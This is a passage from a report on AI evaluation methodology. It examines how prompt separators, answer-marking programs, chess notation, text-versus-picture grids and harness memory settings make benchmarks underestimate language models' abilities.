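The group recommends starting the prompt with a line that names the separator. This line gives no hint about the answers, so it meets the condition for a re-encoding test. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score across the separators from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. Many of the original prompts had therefore failed to elicit abilities that the models had.

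Naming the separator did not reliably make scores more stable, though. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's scores with the extra line ranged from 28.0% to 74.4%, a wider range than without it. An evaluator who adds the line still can't assume that one separator will show what the model can do.

### Right answers that the marking method misses

Sometimes a model answers correctly but the marking method fails to detect it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that differed in wording, in the labels on the options and in how they asked for the answer. They marked the results with standard methods, then had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

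The standard method for scoring ARC-Challenge was to compare the probabilities the model gave to the options. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by that method ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%, depending on the template. When Gemini judged Gemma's written replies instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation across templates of only half a percentage point. Gemma could evidently answer the questions under every template, but under some of them the probabilities did not match the answer it would have written.

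The judge also made rankings more consistent. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. For the same models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

To check the judge, people marked the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, either every reply was right or every reply was wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect, but on GPQA Diamond the figure was only 52%. A model's average can stay about the same while its answers to individual questions change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. That matters if an evaluator wants to know whether a model can solve a particular dangerous problem.

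Some of the differences that Su's group found may also come from marking, since they scored the open models by probabilities. *Flaw or Artifact?* did not vary the separator between examples, so its results cannot be used to estimate this effect. Su's group could not obtain probabilities for GPT-4o, so they searched its written replies for answers. The standard program misread the replies, so the group wrote a new one. GPT-4o then scored 78.6% with `@` as the separator and 33.0% with `?`, a larger difference than any of the open models showed on MMLU. It scored below 60% only with the question mark and the colon. The new program may have misread some replies too, which could account for part of those two drops.

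Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe a clearer marking error in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They trained several open models to reason in Greek and asked for the final answer on a separate line, but their program ignored that line and marked the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program took its answer from the explanation. On one set of questions, this error made a Greek-trained model look 29.8 points better than the original, which tended to write longer replies.

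The program also read Greek numbers by English rules. For example, it read 114.200, which English writes as 114,200, as 114.2, and so marked correct answers wrong. This affected only five of 1,100 maths answers, but a test written entirely in English would not have revealed the error.

When a marking program scores a right answer as wrong, the test gives a false negative even though the model's reply shows the ability. Anyone who reads a sample of the replies can find the error, and a better marking program will fix it without any change to the prompt.

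### A deficit that disappeared with a letter-only prompt

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also withdrew a finding because it depended on the answer format. Their Greek-trained models scored 3.0 points lower than the original model on commonsense questions. The deficit appeared in all 12 versions they had trained, so it looked as if the training had made the models forget something. But when they asked the same 300 questions and told the models to reply with only a letter, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

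The letter-only prompt was no use for testing logic. On questions with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Logic problems usually take several steps, and a model allowed to write only a letter probably cannot work through them. On the commonsense questions, the deficit appeared only when the models reasoned at length. An evaluator who used either prompt for both subjects would have drawn a wrong conclusion about one of them.

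The evidence that the models forgot nothing is weaker than the reversal suggests. On 300 questions, a gain of 1.7 points amounts to about five answers. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one training run with different random seeds, the overall score moved by up to 7.7 points, more than either the deficit or the gain. On a larger set of commonsense questions, their released Qwen model scored 6.6 points below the original, and still 4 points below when they counted only replies that gave an answer in the requested form. The experiment shows that the first deficit depended on the format, but it doesn't show whether the models lost some ability.

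*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger effect of reply length. On 115 problems where small models had beaten large ones, asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Hakim concludes that the usual prompts hide what large models can do. However, these problems made up only 7.7% of those tested, and Hakim picked them because the large models had done badly on them. Scores on problems that models have failed before tend to rise under almost any new prompt. On questions about a reading passage, asking for brief answers left the large models slightly further behind.

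### Format effects in reasoning models

Evidence so far suggests that prompt wording affects reasoning models less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight such models, all from 2025, on 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. The first prompt simply asked for the answer, the second told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and the third demanded only a letter.

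No model's accuracy differed significantly across the prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. The six stronger models all scored above 93%, so a better prompt could not have raised their scores much. The results for the two small models are more informative, because they scored between 56% and 64% and could have improved much more. Their scores changed by at most 1.5 points, although the test was not precise enough to rule out a true difference of 2 points or more.

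Asking for only a letter did not lower accuracy here, unlike in the Greek logic test. The instruction shortened the reply, but the models could still reason before answering. When Ku switched off that reasoning in the two models where this was possible, accuracy fell by up to 8 points.

On a separate exam with 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. That difference was statistically significant, but it did not recur on the larger test of 1,037 questions. Some of the large format effects that researchers have found on short tests may also be due to chance.

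These results don't show that format no longer matters, because Ku changed the instructions and the order of the options but not the separators or the layout. Reasoning models can also fail to give their answers in the form that a marking program expects. After its Greek training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b left out the requested answer line on 70% of questions. Its maths score fell from 90.7% to 74.6%, though it was right in 92.2% of the maths replies that included the line. Those may have been the easier questions, but much of the apparent loss in maths ability was probably a failure to follow the answer format.

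### Chess from a record of moves

In a chess game, the model has to read a new input before every move, and an evaluator can write that input in two standard ways. A game record lists the moves in order, as in `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`. Board notation lists the pieces on each row of the board but not the moves that led to the position.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. He gave it the start of a game record, with a header naming two world-class players, and took its continuation as the next move. The model played roughly as well as a skilled human and made at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

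This model played well only when it had the full game record, even though board notation shows where every piece stands and a game record has to be replayed to work that out. Carlini wanted to test the model on chess puzzles that came with board notation alone, so he had to track down the games they were taken from. The model probably did better with game records because its training data contained many of them and far less board notation. A model may do worse with a form that shows the structure of a task more directly if it has rarely seen that form.

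Carlini then used another program to replace the real moves with legal but absurd ones that led to the same position. For example, a player might give away the queen for nothing. With these moves in the prompt, the model solved only half as many puzzles. The best move depends almost entirely on the position, so the absurd moves kept the model from showing some of the skill it had shown with the real ones.

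Carlini suggests two possible reasons. The model may take the odd moves as a sign that the players are weak and continue the record as weak players would, even though it could still find the good move. In support of this, when he began a game with a well-known joke opening, the model gave an equally bad reply. The odd moves may instead make the model lose track of where the pieces are. Carlini's experiment can't separate these explanations.

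Spaces also caused trouble in chess. Carlini left no space at the end of his prompts, for the same reason as in the multiple-choice tests. In one game, his opponent castled kingside, written `O-O`, and the model continued with `-O`, which changed the move to queenside castling, `O-O-O`. This was a reasonable way to continue the text, though it made no sense as a chess move.

### Chess in chat models

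The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, also from 2023, looked at the chat version of GPT-3.5. With a special prompt and the full game record sent at every turn, the model played legally for 20 to 30 moves and beat the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. In ordinary conversation, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The format made much less difference for GPT-4, which could play legally for a long time without the special prompt. The post describes only a handful of games, so it shows that the format can matter but does not reliably measure how much.

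In November 2024, the blogger dynomight tried a wider range of models and found that nearly all were terrible at chess, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still the exception. In a follow-up, summarised by Willison (2024), dynomight attributed much of the problem to presenting the game as a chat. The two prompt changes that helped GPT-4o most were including three examples of a game record followed by a legal move, and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

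Most of that improvement probably came from ability that GPT-4o already had. Three examples show the model what kind of answer to give but teach it very little chess. Having the model repeat the moves adds no information about the game, though some of the gain may come from the extra computation this allows before the model chooses a move. The repetition also puts the new move directly after an unbroken game record, much as it would be in the training data.

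Finding these changes took a lot of trial and error. In the comments on the first post, dynomight compared the work to programming with an undocumented tool that sometimes does amazing things if every setting is right. An evaluator with a fixed list of prompts and a deadline might well have stopped earlier and reported that GPT-4o could not play chess.

Some of the other models may have lacked the ability. Willison noted that no model from another company had yet shown any talent for chess, and he suspected that training data was the reason. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included game records, all from players rated 1800 or higher, which is a strong club level. If other companies used few such records, a better prompt would have made little difference. Format did affect the open models, which played much worse when the prompt ended with a space, so the prompts for the reported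 games did not include one.

Fine-tuning a model on a task does not always remove the effect of format. In experiments from early 2024, researchers fine-tuned the chat version of GPT-3.5 to play chess, using several prompt formats. The versions that received the game as one block of moves played very similarly to one another. Those that received each move as a separate chat message still made more illegal moves, even though they had been trained on that format. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model in only one format could therefore underestimate what it can do in another.

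## The same puzzle shown as text and as a picture

Showing a puzzle as a picture or as text can affect a model's score even more than the layout of the prompt does. On one set of puzzles made of coloured squares, switching the format changed a model's score from 77% to less than 6%.

### From coloured squares to digits

The puzzles follow the design of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. ARC is unrelated to the ARC-Challenge science questions mentioned earlier. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every square right. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each square has one of ten colours. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only basic ideas that people share,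 such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

People see the grids as pictures. Language models usually receive them as tables of digits, with one digit for each colour. This is a black grid with a blue block and a short yellow line:

```
0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 4
0 1 1 0 4
0 0 0 0 4
```

Here 0 means black, 1 means blue and 4 means yellow. A program can convert the digits into a picture and back without any information about the rule. Comparing a model's scores on the two forms is therefore close to an ideal re-encoding test.

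### Three models on ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues made this comparison with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to state the rule in words and then give the final grid as digits, whether they received the puzzle as digits or as pictures. The human score comes from an earlier study in which people saw pictures and drew their answers with an editing tool. The table gives the percentage of grids that were right on the first try, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

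| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

o3 did slightly better than people when the puzzles were shown as digits, but all three models failed almost every puzzle shown as a picture. Python helped o3 with the pictures, probably because it could write code that found the squares with image-processing software. Without Python, going from low to medium reasoning effort raised o3's score on digits from 68.3% to 77.1%, but its score on pictures went from 6.7% to 5.6%.

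The picture test also had requirements unrelated to sight. People could draw their answers, but the models had to turn colours into digits. The prompt listed the ten colours and gave one example, but didn't specify the digit for each colour. It also allowed models to "describe the final grid through natural language", yet the group marked answers in words as wrong. This marking rule affected fewer answers than other format problems did.

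Strict marking mattered more for Claude's score on digits. Some answers had brackets around the rows, or commas or slashes between them. When the group accepted such answers, Claude's score rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as the human score. None of the three models' picture scores changed, so this kind of marking error does not explain the difference between digits and pictures.

### Right rules behind wrong grids

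Because the models had to state a rule, Beger and colleagues could check whether a model that produced a wrong grid had still understood the puzzle. They sorted the rules into those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. One team member judged each rule and a second reviewed the decision. When four people independently judged a sample of 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

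The table shows the results for pictures when the models could use Python.

| | Correct grids (%) | Puzzles with the intended rule (%) | Wrong grids that came with the intended rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23.5 | 20.1 |

Gemini gave the intended rule four times as often as the right grid. Scoring only the grids would have underestimated how well it understood the puzzles.

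The group's figures for o3 without Python separate finding the rule from producing the grid. o3 stated the intended rule on about 55% of puzzles when it received digits and on about 30% when it received pictures. Its share of correct grids fell much further, from 77.1% to 5.6%. The loss of rules is larger if unintended rules that fitted the examples are also counted, with the share falling from about 83% to 36%. Pictures therefore made it harder for o3 both to find a rule and to apply it.

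The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place, or gave a colour the wrong digit. The group judged that visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers to the picture puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. These figures cover only the answers that the group could assess, from models with Python.

The size of the answer mattered too. In puzzles about counting, the answer is often a single row or column. Working from pictures with Python, o3 got 53.3% of these right, compared with 61% for people. Other puzzles require the solver to remove stray squares and copy out the rest of a large grid. o3 got 23.3% of these right from pictures, compared with 89% for people. It got only 46.7% right when the same puzzles were shown as digits, so it struggled with large grids in both forms.

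Stating a rule is easier than producing a grid, because a model can correctly state a rule like "Remove the top and bottom objects" even if it has misjudged the position of half the squares. The rules are good evidence that the models had found many of the patterns, but they do not show that the models could have finished the puzzles from the pictures alone.

### Shortcuts in the digits

The scores on digits, by contrast, overstated how often the models found the intended rule. When the models got the puzzles as digits and could use Python, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude. For people it was about 7%, although Beger and colleagues could not classify another 19% of the rules that people gave.

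In one puzzle about "above and below", a few squares were in the wrong place and had a different colour from the rest. o3's rule was to find the colour with the largest number and look straight upwards from it. This fitted the examples only because the misplaced squares' colour happened to have the higher number in both. The digits give the colours an order that they lack in the picture, so nobody looking at the picture could use this rule, and the two forms are not perfectly equivalent.

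A model that produces the right grid with an unintended rule has still solved the puzzle, so the score on digits is a fair measure of how many puzzles it can solve. The score is too high as a measure of humanlike abstraction, because a rule like o3's would fail if someone recoloured the same puzzle. People might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested that.

In a smaller experiment, the group replaced each digit with a symbol, such as `!` for 0 and `?` for 1. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. The group suspects that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the digit format, and that the usual scores therefore overstate its general ability.

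The same drop could occur if symbols are harder for the model to read than digits, perhaps because the tokenizer joins some of them together. In that case the lower score would understate the model's ability. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour could help to separate these explanations, because it would disrupt any puzzles the model had memorised while keeping the familiar digits.

### Pictures for finding the rule, digits for applying it

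Pictures can also help. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) had the model solve ARC puzzles in two steps, first stating the rule from the examples and then applying it to the new grid. They changed the form of the grids at one step while keeping the other the same. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| | Rule from digits, applied to digits | Rule from pictures, applied to digits | Rule from pictures, applied to pictures |
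|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Both models scored three points higher when they found the rule from pictures instead of text. Their scores fell sharply when they applied the rule to pictures, by more than 20 points for o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, although the paper gives two different sets of figures for it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different strengths of text and pictures. A picture keeps neighbouring squares together, so symmetries and shapes stand out. Digits give the exact value of each square, whereas a model looking at a picture of a 20 by 20 grid often confuses neighbouring squares.

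These results seem to conflict with those of Beger and colleagues, who found that o3 stated the intended rule less often when it saw pictures. But the two groups measured different things. Zhang's group judged a rule by whether it led to the right grid, and the model saw the examples again as digits when it applied the rule. By then it had seen the puzzle in both forms, and it could correct a slightly wrong rule. The three-point gain may come more from seeing both forms than from any advantage of pictures alone.

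The group then had models use pictures to find the rule and digits to apply it. They also drew each answer as a picture, had the model compare it with the examples, and let it try again if something looked wrong. This method improved on digits alone by up to 4.33%. Some of the gain could come from the extra computation used in the additional attempts. However, the group found that having a model check its answers in text alone often did not help.

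### Nine ways to write a grid

Evaluators who choose digits still have to decide how to arrange them. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, compared nine layouts while building a system to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Here is a small grid in three layouts of the kinds he tried:

```
Comma-separated values:
0,0,0
1,1,1

Python lists:
[[0,0,0],[1,1,1]]

Coordinates of the coloured squares:
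(2,1)=1  (2,2)=1  (2,3)=1
```

Comma-separated values worked best, and performance was about 10% lower with a poor layout. Coordinates did substantially worse, as did binary masks, which mark squares with only zeros and ones. Land does not give a score for each layout. He notes that models have trouble producing the worst layouts, so some of the loss may come from writing the answer rather than reading the puzzle.

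His system made up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts used text, some used pictures, and some had the model write a program. GPT-5.2 then compared the attempts and chose two answers. In official results released in February 2026, the system solved 72.9% of a non-public set of puzzles, compared with 54.2% for the best single model.

In a separate run on public puzzles, there were 130 test grids for which the system made every attempt. It solved 17 of these with pictures but not text, and 13 with text but not pictures. Six grids were solved only with pictures, two only with text and seven only with code. In one puzzle, the rule was to enlarge a small region, like a magnifying glass. Seven of the ten picture attempts solved it, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the eleven code attempts. An evaluator who made a single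 attempt with text would probably have recorded a failure.

Models did slightly better with pictures than with text here, which is very different from o3's results a few months earlier. The comparison is uneven, though, because there were ten attempts with pictures and eight with text, and the two groups did not have the same mix of models. Land also added the picture to an otherwise similar prompt, so the models given pictures may have had the digits as well.

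He found in early experiments that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, though he gives no figures. He suspects that exact pictures led the models to go through the grid square by square instead of looking for shapes. The finding suggests that a less accurate picture can sometimes bring out more of a model's ability.

### Why pictured words lower scores

Few people need an AI model to solve coloured grids, but many give models screenshots or scanned pages. Studies from 2026 give conflicting explanations for why models do worse with these images than with text.

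Sun and colleagues think models do worse on questions shown as pictures because they skip reasoning steps. Across the models and tests they studied, calculation errors made up 11.1% of the mistakes on text questions and 16.7% of the mistakes on picture questions. The share of mistakes due to missing knowledge hardly changed.

Their training experiment supports this explanation. Training only the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, and leaving its vision encoder unchanged, raised its score on maths problems shown as pictures from 30.71% to 92.72%. The encoder must already have been passing on enough information to solve most of the problems.

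*VISTA-Bench* instead attributes lower scores on pictured questions to weak perception. It compares typed and pictured versions of 1,500 questions, some of which also come with an ordinary image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.9% with typed questions and 80.3% with pictured ones, while GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%. As evidence, the paper notes that a Qwen model's score fell less than that of an InternVL model that did worse on text-reading tests. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but the effects of type size and font also suggest that legibility plays some part.

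On *VISTA-Bench* questions without any other image, GPT-5.2 scored 83.2% when the question was given as text and 70.2% when it was shown as a picture, a loss of 13 points. Sun and colleagues found that it lost only 1.4 points on MMLU, a knowledge test that *VISTA-Bench* also draws on. The choice of questions, the way the text was drawn and the reasoning settings could all have contributed to the difference, so a gap found in one test may not appear in another.

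When pictures of things replace words, models can also fail because they don't recognise what is pictured. *TokenSwap* made this change to MMLU questions, and scores fell by an average of 19.6 points across 42 models. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others lost 25.5. The loss was much smaller when the images showed the printed words, so most of the difficulty was in recognising the things in the pictures. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, as it widened the gap for one Qwen model and narrowed it for another.

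Some of that loss may come from unclear pictures. Two people correctly identified what the pictures showed 92% and 89% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The questions had between four and five pictures on average. If the identification errors were spread evenly, about a third of the questions would include a picture that a person might misread, although the rest of the question would often make its meaning clear.

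Both explanations can be right, but for different inputs. Models often seem able to read clean printed text but not to reason about it enough. When the input is a picture of objects, they may fail to recognise them.

Models sometimes do better with pictures even when the material is text. Sun and colleagues asked five models questions about scientific papers, and all five did better with images of the original pages than with typed text. GPT-5.2 scored 77.25% with the images and 51.92% with the text. The researchers think this is because the models had seen many such documents in training. However, the researchers made images of only the relevant pages, which may have spared the models some searching. If the two versions did contain the same material, the typed test missed an ability the models had.

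### When a failure to see counts as a false negative

Whether o3's 5.6% is a false negative depends on what the evaluator wants to test. If the question is whether o3 can work out abstract rules and apply them, the picture test gives the wrong answer, because the same model solved 77.1% of the puzzles from digits at the same reasoning effort and without tools. For that question, seeing the squares is only an auxiliary task demand.

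The result is valid if the claim is that o3 cannot solve these puzzles by looking at them. Seeing the squares is then part of the task, so success with digits does not show that o3 can solve the puzzles as pictures. This is a real weakness, and it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the model to read diagrams or work from a camera.

Many practical claims fall between these two. Giving o3 access to Python raises its score to 29.2% when a user has only a picture of the grid. If the user can write a short program to read the colours, they can give o3 the digits instead and expect a score near 77%. As an estimate of what such users could achieve, 5.6% is far too low, even though o3 itself reads images poorly.

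This solution does not work for photographs. One question in a recent test is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Anyone who described the photograph in enough detail to answer this would already have checked each mug for steam. A model given that description would only have to count, so its success would be little evidence that it could have answered from the photograph.

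### Vision in late 2026

The mug question comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 recent models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy. Of these questions, 316 included a picture. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Current models can therefore see far better than o3's results on ConceptARC might suggest.

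Errors in visual perception still accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these causes, and a second model attributed almost the same share, 72%, to visual errors.

Since 58% of the questions had pictures, part of that 73% reflects the choice of questions, and the accuracy on each type of question is more informative. On the original version of each question, the models averaged 98% in mathematics and symbol handling and 83% in vision. People, tested on a larger set of candidate questions, did better in vision (84%) than in mathematics (76%). Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so models may make fewer errors on everyday pictures.

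Extra reasoning still helps little with vision, as with o3. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased this rate from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Evaluators who find a weakness in vision therefore cannot assume that more reasoning would remove it.

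Kelly and colleagues argue that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, because in almost every group they got at least one answer right in 16 tries. This standard is generous, since a model can meet it by correctly answering just one of the four versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that some failures persist over repeated tries. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try, and with four tries it answered only 97.9% correctly at least once.

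In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three versions combined in 11 of 324. An evaluator who used only the difficult version would have concluded that most of these models lacked a skill they regularly showed on very similar questions. But the versions can differ in their details and answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input's form. Finding out whether the models could solve the difficult version would require showing them the same scene in another form, such as a larger or clearer picture.

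## Interactive games and the history a model is allowed to see

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small computer games, can depend heavily on what the harness lets it see of its own past. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 belongs to the same series as the coloured-grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and makes one move. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, click on a square or undo the previous move. The board doesn't change until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help.

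The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, cd82, in which one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this and also that the goal is to recreate a picture in the top left corner. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

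Of the 135 games, 25 are public and anyone can play them. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. The public games are easier, and developers can study them while building their systems. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. A score on the public games therefore can't be compared directly with a score on the others.

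### How the scoring magnifies confusion

The score for each level depends on how many moves the model makes compared with a middle-ranking player among the people who completed it:

level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)²

If the person needed 10 moves and the model needed 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 1%. If the model needed 20, it scores 25%. Only moves count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Official runs stop when the model has used about five times the human number of moves on a level, so a model that needed 100 moves here would actually score zero.

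Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. The model has to complete the levels in order, and its score for the game can't exceed the total weight of the levels it has completed.

Suppose a person needs 10 moves for each of five levels, and a model needs 10 extra moves to work out the controls. If the model remembers the controls, it scores 25% on the first level, 100% on the rest and 95% overall. If it has to work them out again on every level, it scores 25% overall. If it never finishes the third level, it can't score more than 20%, even if it played the first two perfectly. Early confusion therefore lowers the score only slightly if the model learns from it, but greatly if the model forgets or gets stuck.

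Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, analysed a run in which an agent lost 40.6 points on the public games, mostly because it got stuck. It lost 9.2 points on the levels where it got stuck and 20.1 on later levels it never reached. It lost the other 11.3 through wasted moves on levels it finished.

### What the official harness discarded

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model scored more than 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize later reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. It concluded that the models were reasoning badly. In the game cd82, Opus had learned what both keys did by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 often found the right idea and then abandoned it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but kept returning to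 guesses that the game was something like Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

In July 2026, OpenAI found another explanation for its own models' low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and its oldest messages. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking that led to them. Such a model might well reopen questions it had already settled, as GPT-5.5 seemed to do. Opus 4.7's tendency to stick to a wrong theory is harder to explain this way.

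OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in its input. When a conversation gets too long, compaction replaces it with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Together, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

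This is good evidence that the official harness gave a false negative for any threshold between those two scores. The settings work the same way in every game, and they preserve only information that the model itself saw or wrote. More thinking can't explain the gain, because the model produced only about a sixth as many output tokens.

The harness explains only part of Sol's low score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so Sol still played less efficiently than the average tester. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, and only for the public games. Sol's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%, and the experiment doesn't show how much the two settings would have raised it.

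### Scores under both harnesses

ARC Prize responded by testing models in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every model. It does not keep private reasoning, but it prompts the model to use its visible reply to record anything it may need later. The Provider Adapter uses each developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction.

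ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large at the same setting. Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do well with the Standard harness, but with the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. At maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and that run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

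Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain this. With reasoning switched off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, turning reasoning on moved useful work out of the reply and into the reasoning, which the harness deleted.

Astra adapted to the Standard harness by writing very compact notes. One note was `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which recorded the turn number, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction the player faced. The Standard harness measures, among other things, how well a model can decide what it will need to know later.

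Scores have risen further since then, but the difference between the harnesses remains. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Faisal doesn't say which games the results cover, but they are probably the semi-private ones, because ARC Prize doesn't put scores from the public set on its official leaderboard.

| Model | Games | Official or Standard harness (%) | Reasoning retained and history summarised, or Provider Adapter (%) |
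|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 81.2 | – |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points on the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra gets the maximum score, so Fable can at best tie. The choice of harness therefore affects which model looks best, as the choice of separator did in multiple-choice tests.

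### Which part of the history mattered

The Provider Adapter differs from the Standard harness in several ways. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to find out which difference produces the gain by changing one at a time. He tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The table gives the score for each game.

| What the model receives from earlier turns | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Average |
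|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent turns, with an invitation to take notes (Standard) | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summary of old turns, with the invitation | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summary of old turns, without the invitation | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Summary and the model's own reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

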